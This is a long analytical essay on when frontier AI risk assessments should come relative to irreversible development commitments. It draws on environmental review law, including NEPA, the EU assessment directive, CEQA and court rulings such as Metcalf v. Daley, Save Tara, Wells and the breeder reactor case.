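# When AI Safety Assessment Should Come Before Irreversible Commitment: Lessons from Environmental Review Law

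## Why does the timing of a safety assessment matter?

Environmental review laws require public authorities to study the likely effects of a dam, a road or a pipeline before they build or permit it. The United States started the practice with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), and many other jurisdictions have since adopted versions of it. Courts have had to decide how early in a project the study must come, and when a developer may not divide a project into parts so that each part escapes study or looks harmless, which lawyers call segmentation, piecemealing or salami slicing. Both questions now arise for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) because governments and AI companies have begun to require risk assessments of these models and must decide when during development to require them.

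An early safety assessment has little to examine, because the route of the road is still open or the model does not exist yet. By the time there is plenty to examine, the developer has spent the money and signed the contracts, so little can be changed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and later writers named it the Collingridge dilemma. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the central passage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge gave the example of the automobile. In 1908 it was easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that would follow.

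The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products, deployed it at scale and made it part of social and economic life. More early study would therefore help only up to a point.

The strictness of the dilemma is open to dispute. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a dilemma at all. Collingridge's own wording, which the same work quotes, is fairly mild. He says that in the early stages "not enough can be known" about the harm to warrant controlling the technology, which allows that something can be known. He was also writing about whole technologies and their place in society. A single project is easier to handle because its decisions are made on specific dates. As a project proceeds,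 knowledge about it grows and the developer's freedom to change it shrinks, both in steps but not necessarily the same ones. A legal rule on timing is a choice among those steps. The assessment should come late enough that there is something to assess, but before the irreversible commitment, the step after which the decision-maker can no longer freely refuse or change the project.

### What NEPA requires

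U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as amended to July 2025, binds "all agencies of the Federal Government" but does not put the same duty on private companies. A private mine or pipeline comes under NEPA when the company needs a federal permit or federal money, because a federal agency then has a decision to make. A company that trained an AI model with private money and needed no federal permit would fall outside NEPA, however dangerous the model. NEPA therefore offers such a company lessons only by analogy.

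An agency must issue an environmental impact statement when its proposed action has a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. If the action has no such effect, or if the significance of the effect is unknown, the agency prepares a shorter environmental assessment, which ends with either a finding of no significant impact or a decision that a full statement is necessary. Congress limits an impact statement to 150 pages (300 for an action of extraordinary complexity) and an environmental assessment to 75. The first should take no more than two years and the second no more than one. Agencies can also use categorical exclusions to exempt whole classes of action that normally do little harm from both documents.

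One provision bears on Collingridge's problem. When an agency decides which level of review applies, it does not have to do new scientific research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. The agency can therefore decide without full knowledge, but if an action's significance is unknown, it must still prepare at least the shorter document unless an exclusion applies.

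An impact statement has to cover the action's foreseeable effects, the harm the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing), and the relation between short-term use and long-term productivity. The last item is "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* show that the phrase was "commitments of resources" until 2023. Taken literally, the newer wording would leave out a private company's spending on computer chips, which is another reason to treat the phrase as an analogy when discussing AI.

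This clause specifies what an agency must write about but sets no explicit deadline. The timing comes partly from the statute's requirement that the statement accompany the proposal through the agency's review. *National Environmental Policy Act*, an overview from the Administrative Conference of the United States, adds that agencies must make the statement and the relevant comments public. Courts then developed a stricter rule based on the clause's words about commitment. It requires an agency to finish its assessment before it binds itself, as in *Metcalf v. Daley*, a 2000 ruling on whaling.

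NEPA is a procedural law, so an agency must look at the consequences but may still go ahead. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Finishing a review does not automatically grant or deny approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, a briefing on an earlier reform bill. However, an agency may need a finished review before it can issue a permit.

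Congress has now written this limit into the statute. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. Major business groups and both the fossil fuel and renewable energy industries backed it, while many large environmental groups opposed it (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). The sponsors' text calls the result of a NEPA review an "informational document" and adds that nothing in the Act "mandates a particular outcome" (U.S. Senate, *Substitute Amendment to Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

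The larger change is in what happens when a review is bad. Before the new law, challengers had up to six years to sue, and a court could cancel the approval or halt construction. Now, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), challengers have 150 days and must have raised the issue during the public comment period, and a court can only send a flawed review back to the agency while the project proceeds. Challengers whose only complaint is a possible breach of NEPA can also no longer get a preliminary injunction, an order that halts work while the case is pending. In a memo against the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) argued that this remedy makes NEPA documents meaningless, since an agency that does minimal work puts the project at no risk. Bookbinder also conceded that courts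 had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, because the agency would probably reach the same decision again. Even before the signing, Farber (2026) wrote in *What’s Left of NEPA?* that NEPA had been "dramatically weakened in the past three years".

An agency must still assess a project before deciding on it, but if a court finds the assessment inadequate, the new remedy lets the agency fix it after construction has begun. By then little can be changed, which is the problem the older rulings were meant to prevent. Anyone who uses NEPA as a model for AI has to distinguish the rule on when to assess, which courts developed over decades, from its enforcement, which is now much weaker.

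### The European and Californian versions

The European Union has required environmental impact assessment since 1985, and its current directive dates from 2011, with major amendments in 2014. A national authority must assess any project likely to have significant environmental effects before granting development consent, the decision that entitles the developer to proceed. Assessment is compulsory for some types of project, such as large power stations and motorways. For others, the member state decides whether to require it, either by setting thresholds or case by case. The directive covers private projects, so in this respect it is a closer fit for AI companies than NEPA. The authority must take the findings into account, but the directive does not require it to refuse a harmful project.

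The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 binds state and local agencies, including when they approve private projects. Its full assessment is called an environmental impact report. CEQA's substantive requirements go further than NEPA's. An agency may not approve a project with significant effects if feasible alternatives or mitigation measures would substantially lessen them. If serious harm remains unavoidable, the agency can still approve the project, but it must explain in writing which benefits outweigh the harm.

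### How a developer makes a frontier model

The question of when to assess an AI model makes little sense unless the reader knows the order of the steps in making one. Those steps are less familiar than the planning, permitting and construction of a road.

To develop a model, a company first buys or rents large numbers of specialised chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them, often long before it has settled the model's design. Pretraining, the next stage, usually takes weeks or months. During pretraining, the model learns to predict data, mostly text, by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

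The developer then uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Modern models get much of their skill at acting over many steps, with tools and access to computer systems, from this stage. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both training runs, and their training compute is the number of arithmetic operations they use, counted in FLOP.

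After that, the developer tests the model and may then deploy it internally, which means staff and automated systems inside the company use it to write code and run experiments. Selected partners, such as early customers or outside testers, often get access next. External release comes last, when the developer either offers the model as a service it can switch off or publishes the weights, which it cannot take back.

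In practice, the steps overlap. Developers test unfinished versions during training, do more reinforcement learning on models already in internal use, and use one model to help build its successor. Harm can also occur before release, as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face showed.

An assessor can learn different things at each of these points. Before pretraining, the assessor can examine the plan, the budget and the record of earlier and smaller models. Training compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate it at this stage, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that the law's language had already begun to look outdated, because progress was coming from sources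 other than ever larger pretraining runs. After pretraining, assessors can test the model itself, though it is still in a raw form. They can observe most of what it can do as an agent only after reinforcement learning. To learn what people do with it, they have to wait until it is in real use.

The dilemma reappears here over months instead of decades. Two of the problems in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing such models, closely match the two sides of the dilemma. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, which makes early assessment hard. Models can also spread quickly, which makes late assessment useless if others already have copies.

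Developers have three main tools for assessing risk, and they suit different moments. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do specified dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It needs a model to test, so it cannot come before training, although evaluations of an earlier model can inform the plan for the next one. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which risks to assess, when to assess them, and how to act on the results. If the evaluation shows that the model could help the novice, the framework might require stronger protection of the weights before anyone uses the model. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That use can be a training run as well as a public launch, so a developer could write a safety case before the model exists. It would have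 to rely on containment and on evidence from earlier models, so it would be weaker on what the new model can do.

### Earlier proposals to borrow impact assessment

Legal scholars began applying the environmental model to computing well before frontier AI was a concern. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, treated surveillance in public spaces as a form of pollution because it harms the people being watched but not the watcher. He proposed an updated environmental impact statement that would require anyone planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces to disclose the plan publicly, so that people could debate it with better information.

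Impact assessments for algorithms followed soon after. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) offered public agencies a framework, similar to environmental impact assessment, for deciding where, if anywhere, automated decision systems are acceptable. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) described such assessments as an emerging way to hold accountable the organisations that build and deploy these systems. Canada already requires them in government. The EU's AI Act includes a related requirement. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy them. That duty falls on the organisation that uses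 the system, usually after someone else has finished building it.

Some work on frontier AI proposes much earlier assessment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a sequence in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually might need approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. It argues that sharing a risk assessment would add little burden because companies already do a lot of planning and internal checks before a large run. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much an assessment can reveal about a model before it is trained.

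The rulings on timing and segmentation have received little attention in this literature, which has mostly borrowed the environmental impact statement and the practice of publishing it. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for standard disclosures about AI services, summarizes the American timing rule in one line, saying that the statement comes before large construction starts. The courts' test can apply well before that, when an agency signs a contract. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, comes closer with "pause points", moments in development when a firm can pass information to a regulator. But a pause point depends on when a firm has something to report, whereas a court applying the NEPA rule must determine when the agency was no longer free to reject the project.

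## How early must an environmental assessment come?

American law requires an agency to finish its assessment before it binds itself, but doesn't specify a date or project stage, so courts have to decide which step was the commitment. The Supreme Court held in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) that an agency needs no impact statement until it has an actual proposal. Most disputes are about where the commitment falls between the proposal and the start of physical work. Two federal appeals courts wrote most of the important opinions: the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states and much of the country's public land.

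### Oil leases and the right to refuse

A company that wants to drill on federal land first obtains a lease and later submits a drilling plan. In the early 1980s the Forest Service treated the lease as having no environmental effect and put off detailed study until someone proposed a well. The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983) was the first NEPA challenge to onshore federal oil leasing, according to the National Academies.

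The case concerned the Palisades, a roadless area of 247,000 acres in the national forests of Idaho and Wyoming. On about 80% of the land, the leases barred any use of the surface unless the Forest Service approved it. On the remaining 28,000 acres, the government could attach conditions to drilling but could not refuse it. The Sierra Club conceded that the leases requiring approval did no harm by themselves, so the court had to rule only on the 28,000 acres.

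The government argued that few leases ever lead to drilling, which the court dismissed as a "prophecy" that exploration would mostly fail. The government argued more persuasively that nobody could evaluate the effects of wells without knowing where they would go. The court replied that the Interior Department could wait for specific plans if it kept the authority to bar all activity until they arrived and to reject any plan with unacceptable effects. If it gave up that authority, it had to write the full impact statement "at the point of commitment", when it issued the leases.

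The court's decision depended on the difference between refusing an activity and regulating it, though the government's lawyer told the judges that there was "a very fine line between preclusion and strict control". An agency that can only set conditions has already decided that some drilling and roadbuilding will take place, even if it can still reduce the harm.

The Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988) applied the same test to more than 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of forest in Montana. The trial judge had ruled that every lease needed an impact statement first, including those that let the government veto use of the surface, because he feared "a piecemeal invasion of the forests". The Ninth Circuit reversed him on the leases with a veto and upheld him on the rest.

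The Justice Department's brief in *Sun Exploration and Production Company v. Hodel* describes the court's reasoning, though it argued that the decision was wrong. The ordinary leases allowed the government to impose only reasonable conditions consistent with the lease's purpose. A ban on all drilling would defeat that purpose, so the government could not impose one. The court also doubted that reasonable conditions could make the effects of roads, pipelines and wells insignificant. The government replied, as it had in *Peterson*, that it was too early to predict the size, location and timing of any development. The court answered that an agency facing such uncertainty could instead sell leases that let it veto development.

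In both cases, not knowing a project's effects justifies postponing the study only if the agency also postpones the commitment. This is a practical response to Collingridge's problem because it does not require the agency to predict effects it cannot foresee.

The Tenth Circuit was less strict in *Park County Resources Council* (1987), where it found that development plans were too vague at the leasing stage to require an impact statement. The Justice Department attributed the different results to the land involved: the Palisades, the tract in *Peterson*, was roadless and the Forest Service was keeping it intact while considering permanent protection, but none of the land in *Park County* had that status. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the plans in *Peterson* were also vague and the D.C. Circuit did not accept that as an excuse.

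The test is also easy to satisfy on paper. In January 1989 the Agriculture Department proposed that every lease in a national forest should reserve the government's right to "preclude all operations" where environmental analysis supported doing so. The Justice Department pointed out in its *Kohlman v. Lujan* brief that, on the Ninth Circuit's reading of NEPA, the agencies would then need no impact statement before issuing any such lease. One sentence in the lease would postpone the whole study, though a later proposal to waive a veto over surface use may also require an impact statement, as the National Academies note. But an agency can pass the test without showing that an official would really turn away a company that had held a lease for years and spent money on it.

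*Conner* contains a second, stricter ruling under the Endangered Species Act. Every lease in the case also allowed the government to forbid any activity likely to jeopardise a threatened or endangered species. The court held that a complete veto, though enough to postpone the study under NEPA, was not enough under this Act. The Fish and Wildlife Service had to write an opinion covering every stage, from leasing to the abandonment of the wells, using the best information available at the time. Judge Wallace dissented on this point because he thought the veto made leasing a separate stage. The majority's ruling shows that a legislature can require both an early study and a retained veto, and accept that the early study will be partly speculative.

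### The whaling agreement

An oil lease gives a company a legal right to use land. In the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the government had promised only its support, and the judges disagreed about whether such a promise could count as a commitment.

The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, had a treaty right to hunt whales but had stopped hunting them in the 1920s, after commercial whaling nearly wiped out the gray whale. The government took the recovered population off the endangered list in 1994, and the tribe then asked for help getting a quota from the International Whaling Commission. On 22 March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose a quota and to help manage the hunt. NOAA proposed one that June but withdrew the proposal for lack of votes.

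NOAA had still not assessed the environmental effects. In the summer of 1997 it agreed to do so, after a lawyer for two groups opposed to the hunt complained. On 13 October it signed a second, nearly identical agreement with the tribe. Four days later it published its final environmental assessment, which found no significant impact, and the Commission met the next day. The Commission approved a joint quota for the Makah and a Siberian people, and the Makah expected to take about four whales a year from it.

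The majority placed the commitment in March 1996, more than a year before the assessment. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result of an assessment but did not. If the assessment had found significant effects, NOAA might have had to break its contract. The majority also thought it "highly likely" that the promise had slanted the assessment. As evidence, it cited a statement in the assessment that any sign of wavering support would probably cause a difficult controversy with the tribe.

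The majority kept its ruling narrow. Before finishing an assessment, an agency may develop a proposal, name a preferred option and even lend some support to a plan, but it may not bind itself. The court ordered a new assessment and suspended the agreement in the meantime.

Judge Kleinfeld, in dissent, accepted the rule that assessment must come before an irreversible commitment but disagreed with the majority about when that commitment occurred. As he read *Conner*, the question was whether the harm could follow the signature without further government approval. The Makah could not lawfully hunt whales until the Commission had approved a quota and NOAA had then issued regulations. The 1996 agreement required NOAA to revise its regulations within 30 days of a quota, but the 1997 agreement, which replaced it, required only the tribe to adopt regulations. The government could therefore still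 change its mind. The Makah might have felt betrayed, but no court would have forced the government to go ahead.

He also objected to the cost. The assessment was 200 single-spaced pages long and relied on expensive expert work, and in 1996 the Commission seemed likely to refuse the quota anyway. He compared doing an assessment at that point to paying for a wedding before the couple is engaged.

On bias, Kleinfeld pointed out that the majority had found no actual mistake in the assessment. Agencies always have a preferred outcome, he argued, and will stop recording it if courts penalise them for doing so. He thought an assessment rarely changes the minds of the officials who started a project, and is more useful for giving Congress, opponents and the public the facts they need to stop or alter the project.

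Kleinfeld read *Conner* more literally than the majority did, although he admitted that the timing question was close. The majority's best evidence is the 1996 agreement, which NOAA signed without any assessment and which did bind it to revise its rules. The dispute over contracts rests on a disagreement about the purpose of an assessment. An assessment meant to inform the agency's own choice has to come before the agency promises anything, while one meant mainly for outsiders can come later, as long as it precedes the harm. But Kleinfeld's later timing works only where outsiders can intervene, as the Whaling Commission could here.

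### Money spent on preparation

Nearly every project requires some spending before the final decision, and planning would be impossible if all of it counted as a commitment. The Ninth Circuit considered such spending in *WildWest Institute v. Bull* (2008). The Forest Service wanted to thin and log part of the Bitterroot National Forest in Montana, where fires had affected more than 307,000 acres in 2000. While the public was still commenting on the draft impact statement, the agency spent $208,000 marking trees to be cut under its preferred plan. Environmental groups argued that this spending had committed the agency to that plan.

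The court disagreed. Its earlier cases had mostly been about committing natural resources, such as land or timber, not an agency's money. It accepted that money can sometimes have the same effect. An agency that spent most or all of a limited budget on preparations useful for only one option might well have limited its choice, but the $208,000 was clearly too small for that.

The Forest Service's later conduct was stronger evidence than the sum. Its final plan left out 410 acres of trees that it had already marked, abandoning some of the preparation it had paid for, and in all it dropped 1,534 acres from its proposed treatments after objections. But such evidence appears only afterwards, so it can help a judge but not an official deciding when to begin an assessment.

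The opinion's general test comes from a 2005 ruling on a proposed Navy landing field. An agency may concentrate on its preferred plan, but not to the point of limiting the choice of reasonable alternatives. On this approach, the amount spent matters less than the share of the budget it uses and whether the work would be of any use under a different plan. The court did not say what share would be too much.

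### A conditional agreement in West Hollywood

The oil cases suggest that an agency could easily sign early and study later by adding a clause that makes the deal conditional on environmental review. The California Supreme Court considered such a clause in *Save Tara v. City of West Hollywood* (2008). CEQA requires an impact report before an agency approves a project, so the court had to decide when approval had occurred.

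The city owned a large old house, known locally as Tara, that a resident had donated. Two nonprofit developers wanted to build about 35 apartments for low-income elderly people on the site, and the federal housing department had approved a $4.2 million grant. In 2004, before anyone had written an impact report, the city agreed to transfer the property to the developers and lend them up to $1 million. The agreement made the transfer conditional on compliance with CEQA, so on paper the city could still refuse.

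The court held that the city had already approved the project. Almost half a million dollars of the loan was for early work and did not depend on the environmental review, and the city would not get this money back if it later rejected the project. City officials had also told the public and the federal housing department that the development would go ahead, and the city had begun arranging to move the existing tenants out. Together, these facts showed that the city had committed itself to a particular project despite the condition.

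The court rejected two simpler rules. The city argued that an agreement conditional on CEQA compliance was never an approval. The court feared that agencies would then add a standard compliance clause, make their real decision about the project, and treat the impact report as a formality. The opponents argued that any agreement was an approval once the project was defined well enough for a meaningful study. The court thought this went too far, because agencies often have to negotiate with developers and explore a plan before they can decide whether to pursue it. California's rules also let an agency agree to buy land for a project before the review if its use of the land remains conditional on CEQA compliance.

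Under the court's own test, judges look at the agreement and the surrounding circumstances to decide whether the agency has, as a practical matter, ruled out alternatives or protective measures that the review should consider, including not building at all. This is stricter than the oil-lease test, which West Hollywood might well have passed because it had kept a formal right to refuse. It is also less predictable, because a developer can read a lease to see who holds the veto but can less easily tell how many public statements and unrecoverable loans add up to an approval.

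### Consent in stages: the *Wells* ruling

European law requires assessment before development consent. This raises a different problem when an authority gives consent in several steps. The leading case is *Wells* (C-201/02), which the European Court of Justice decided in January 2004.

Delena Wells lived next to Conygar Quarry in England. The quarry's permission dated from 1947, but it had long been inactive when she bought her house in 1984. A 1991 British law barred the owners of dormant quarries from resuming work until they had registered the old permission and obtained new planning conditions. In 1997 the responsible minister set 54 conditions for Conygar and left some matters to the local authority, which settled them in 1999, but neither carried out an environmental assessment.

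The British government argued that the real consent was the 1947 permission, granted decades before the directive, and that the new conditions only filled in details. But the court held that the decisions setting those conditions amounted to a new consent, because the owners could not have worked the quarry without them.

The court then gave a general rule for consent in stages. Often a principal decision sets limits that later implementing decisions cannot exceed. In that case, the authority must identify and assess the project's effects at the principal decision stage. It may leave an effect to a later stage only if nobody could have identified it earlier.

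*Wells* therefore allows more than one assessment, but a European authority must assess any effects it can already identify at the principal decision and can leave only the rest for later. In *Peterson*, by contrast, an agency that kept its veto could postpone the entire study, including the parts it could already do. In practice the two rules will often require assessment at the same time, because an implementing decision cannot reopen the main question, so the principal decision is the last chance to refuse the whole project.

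A later ruling, *Barker* (C-290/03, 2006), dealt with effects discovered late, in a case about a leisure complex in Crystal Palace Park, London. English rules allowed an assessment only when the authority granted outline permission, not when it later approved the details. The court held that this was too rigid. If the project's likely significant effects become clear at the second stage, the authority must assess them then.

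The weak point of the European approach is the word "identify". A developer who keeps the early plans vague can claim that an effect was not identifiable, and by the time the details arrive, the authority has already agreed to the project in principle. The oil-lease rule guards against this better because it makes vagueness a reason for the agency to withhold its commitment.

### The American rules in late 2026

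American courts developed their timing rule with help from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978 for all federal agencies. The regulations required agencies to begin the NEPA process at the earliest possible time. For projects that an agency would carry out itself, it had to prepare the impact statement at the feasibility stage, when it decides whether to proceed. The regulations also barred agencies from taking steps before their final decision that would harm the environment or limit their choice of reasonable alternatives.

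Those regulations no longer exist. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council to propose rescinding them. The Council published the rescission in February, effective 11 April 2025, and confirmed it in January 2026. Each agency now relies on the statute and its own procedures.

The loss of the regulations affects some rulings more than others. In *WildWest*, the Ninth Circuit took its test directly from the regulation on interim action. In *Metcalf*, it described the rule against early commitment as an interpretation of the Council's regulations. *Peterson* based its timing rule on the statute's purpose and earlier cases, and cited a regulation only for how an agency decides whether it needs an impact statement. The test of whether an agency has retained the right to refuse therefore has stronger legal support than the rule about alternatives. All three decisions remain precedents,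 but an agency can now argue that *Metcalf* and *WildWest* have lost part of their textual basis.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court directed lower courts to defer to agencies on how much analysis NEPA requires, as the Syracuse Law Review article *Permitting the Future* explains. The ruling was about the extent of a review. It doesn't require judges to accept an agency's own account of when it became committed, but a judge might extend the same deference to that question.

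The Supreme Court now has a case about timing before it. Since 1982 the Air Force has burned and detonated old munitions on Tarague Beach at Andersen Air Force Base in Guam. Mondaq's *Supreme Court to decide case that could redefine boundaries* explains that the Air Force needs a hazardous-waste permit from Guam's environmental agency and must apply to renew it every three years. In May 2021 it applied for a renewal without any NEPA review. The local nonprofit Prutehi Guahan, then called Prutehi Litekyan, sued in January 2022.

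The trial court dismissed the suit, finding that the group had no standing, that the Air Force had taken no final action and that the complaint did not state a valid claim. The Ninth Circuit reversed all three findings, according to the legal archive Oyez. It did so on 13 February 2025, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Department of the Air Force v. Prutehi Guahan* (2025). On 9 March 2026, the justices agreed to review the decision, as Bloomberg Law's *Justices to Hear Air Force Challenge in Guam Munitions Case* (2026) reported.

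*Permitting the Future* describes two issues. One is whether an agency triggers NEPA review when it submits a permit application. The other is whether the permit's environmental procedure can replace a NEPA review.

The question about the application resembles the disagreement in *Metcalf*. If the application is only a request, nothing is settled until Guam's regulator grants the permit, and a study can wait until then. But the Air Force had to choose a method and a place before it could complete the application. If that choice is the commitment, a study that begins after the application comes too late to influence it. Operations have continued because the law automatically extended the 2018 permit while the renewal was pending, according to Oyez.

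The Court heard the case on 7 October 2026 (KGOU, *Supreme Court hears case about military waste disposal in Guam*, 2026). Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* reported that the justices seemed reluctant to bar the challenge just because the regulator had not yet approved the permit, but questions at a hearing are a poor guide to the result. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Supreme Court Poised to Revisit NEPA and RCRA*, expected a decision by the end of June 2027.

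A narrow ruling on when opponents may sue would leave the older commitment cases as they are. A broader ruling that an applicant commits itself to nothing until it has a permit would let any federal agency that needs another body's permission settle its plans before assessing them.

### Four tests for the point of commitment

The cases leave four questions to ask about any step in a project:

- Does the decision-maker still have the right to refuse the project outright, or can it only impose conditions? (*Peterson*, *Conner*)
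- Has the step closed off reasonable alternatives, for instance by using up a limited budget on one of them? (*WildWest*)
- Have promises, loans or public announcements created so much practical momentum that refusal is unlikely, even if it is still legal? (*Metcalf*, *Save Tara*)
- Can anyone identify the effects yet? If only some are identifiable, *Wells* requires the authority to assess those at the principal decision and the rest when they become clear. Under *Peterson* and *Conner*, an agency may wait for better information only while it keeps the right to refuse.

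## When must a new technology be assessed while it is still being developed?

A court can use the date of an oil lease to determine when the government gave up its right to refuse, but the point of commitment in a research programme is harder to identify. The government funds the programme year by year, and by the time anyone formally decides whether to use the technology, there may be little left to decide. The closest environmental precedent for AI, the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), concerns such a programme. No court had previously considered whether NEPA's duties applied to research and development, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973).

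### The breeder reactor programme

Ordinary nuclear reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which is scarce. A fast breeder reactor surrounds its core with the far more common uranium-238 and turns some of it into plutonium that can fuel other reactors. After about ten years, a typical breeder would have made enough plutonium to refuel itself and supply a second reactor of similar size.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, built several experimental breeder reactors in the 1950s. In 1968 it published a ten-volume plan to develop the technology and create an industry that could build and sell the reactors without government help. In 1971 President Nixon committed the country to completing a successful demonstration by 1980. Congress provided $130 million in fiscal 1972, and the Commission expected to spend more than $2 billion in later years. It predicted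 that by 2000 breeders alone would match the total U.S. generating capacity of the early 1970s.

The Commission accepted that it needed an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant, and it had already completed two. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific questions to the public, wanted another for the whole programme. The Commission replied that NEPA applied only to particular facilities. It also said that the programme was still "remote and speculative", so a full study would be premature and rely on guesswork. It was already preparing an "environmental survey" of the whole programme, but it feared that the survey would not be detailed enough to meet NEPA's standard for an impact statement.

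The trial judge sided with the Commission. He told the Institute's lawyer that everyone agreed E = mc² did not need an impact statement, and that someone would certainly have to write one long before a thousand breeder reactors were running across the country. He asked when, between those two points, the duty began.

### Why research spending tilts the later decision

The D.C. Circuit reversed him. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the opinion, found two grounds in the statute. First, the Commission asked Congress for money every year, and he counted each request as a proposal for legislation. Second, the programme was itself a major federal action. Utilities could not build breeders until the Commission had developed them, so developing the technology affected the environment much as granting a construction permit would.

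Wright's practical argument was that new technologies usually come from very large spending on research, and once one is ready for the market, that spending "acts to compel" its use. Suppose an agency spends $2 billion on a reactor and then finds a serious problem with the waste. It cannot get the $2 billion back, so it has to compare a finished reactor with alternatives that still need years of funding. The reactor may win that comparison even if it would have lost at the start. Wright added that how the country divided its research budget would determine which energy sources it had 10, 20 or 30 years later. The Commission admitted that the breeder program had slowed work on other technologies, including rival breeder designs.

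Wright observed in a footnote that the Commission might play down the risks of nuclear power because Congress had told it to develop the technology, and that its spending could create outside interests that wanted the technology used. He thought this made a public document more necessary, because other people could then check the agency's judgement. Judge Kleinfeld later argued in the whaling case that assessments mostly help outsiders, and he was content for them to come fairly late. But outsiders needed the information about the breeder early, because Congress voted on its funding every year.

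### The four questions

Wright faced the dilemma that Collingridge would describe seven years later. He warned agencies against imitating Jules Verne or H. G. Wells, but he did not want them to wait until the technology had proved itself either. To find the right moment, he told them to weigh four questions:

1. How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
2. How much meaningful information is there about its effects, and about the alternatives and their effects?
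3. How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options as it goes along?
4. How severe will the environmental effects be if the technology succeeds?

He thought every answer favoured an immediate statement for the breeder. The budget, the President's deadline and the Commission's own confidence all suggested that commercial reactors were coming. The Commission had separate estimates of the yearly waste from one commercial plant and the number of plants through 2000, so it could work out the total waste. Other options were closing because the government was spending over $100 million a year on the breeder and other technologies were falling behind. The Commission also conceded that by 2000 the country would have some 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated, highly radioactive waste, which would be dangerous for hundreds of years.

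The Commission's own cost-benefit analysis most weakened its claim that it could not predict the programme's environmental effects. The analysis made forecasts past the year 2000 but left out environmental costs, and the Commission had used those forecasts to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Wright saw no reason why environmental forecasts of the same kind would be too unreliable for an impact statement. When a developer says it cannot predict a technology's effects, a good test is to compare that claim with what it tells its funders.

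The opinion gave the Commission some leeway. The statement could say which effects were unknown, and the Commission could amend it as the work went on. The court left the agency to answer the four questions first. The agency was supposed to revisit them regularly, perhaps every year, and give reasons whenever it decided that a statement was not yet due. The Institute had not asked the court to halt the programme, so the court only declared that a statement was due.

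Because all the answers supported the same conclusion, the case gives no guidance on what to do when they conflict, a problem Wright faced two years later.

### Coal, and the need for a proposal

In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1975), environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to require one impact statement for all coal development in the Northern Great Plains, a region covering parts of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. The government was writing statements for individual mines and for its national leasing policy, but it denied having a regional programme. Judge Wright did not accept the denial as decisive. He reasoned that if an agency's own label decided whether a programme existed, the agency could reduce its duties under NEPA by planning less. After reviewing several years of official studies and letters, he concluded that the government was contemplating a regional programme.

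He then adapted the four questions to cover any federal action. Officials could "dream out loud" without an impact statement, but they needed one once the idea took tangible form. This time the answers were mixed. Plenty of information was available, and the harm would be severe because mines and power plants would turn a thinly populated region into a major industrial complex. But the government had not settled its own role and had suspended most approvals, so few options were closing. The court told the agencies to decide within 30 days of a forthcoming report and kept four mining plans on hold until then.

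Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that the breeder case had depended on commitments that went beyond any single facility, because each step in the programme made it harder to abandon the investment for another source of energy. The coal case did differ in this respect. Approving one coal mine did not commit the government to approving the next, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted when it took up the dispute.

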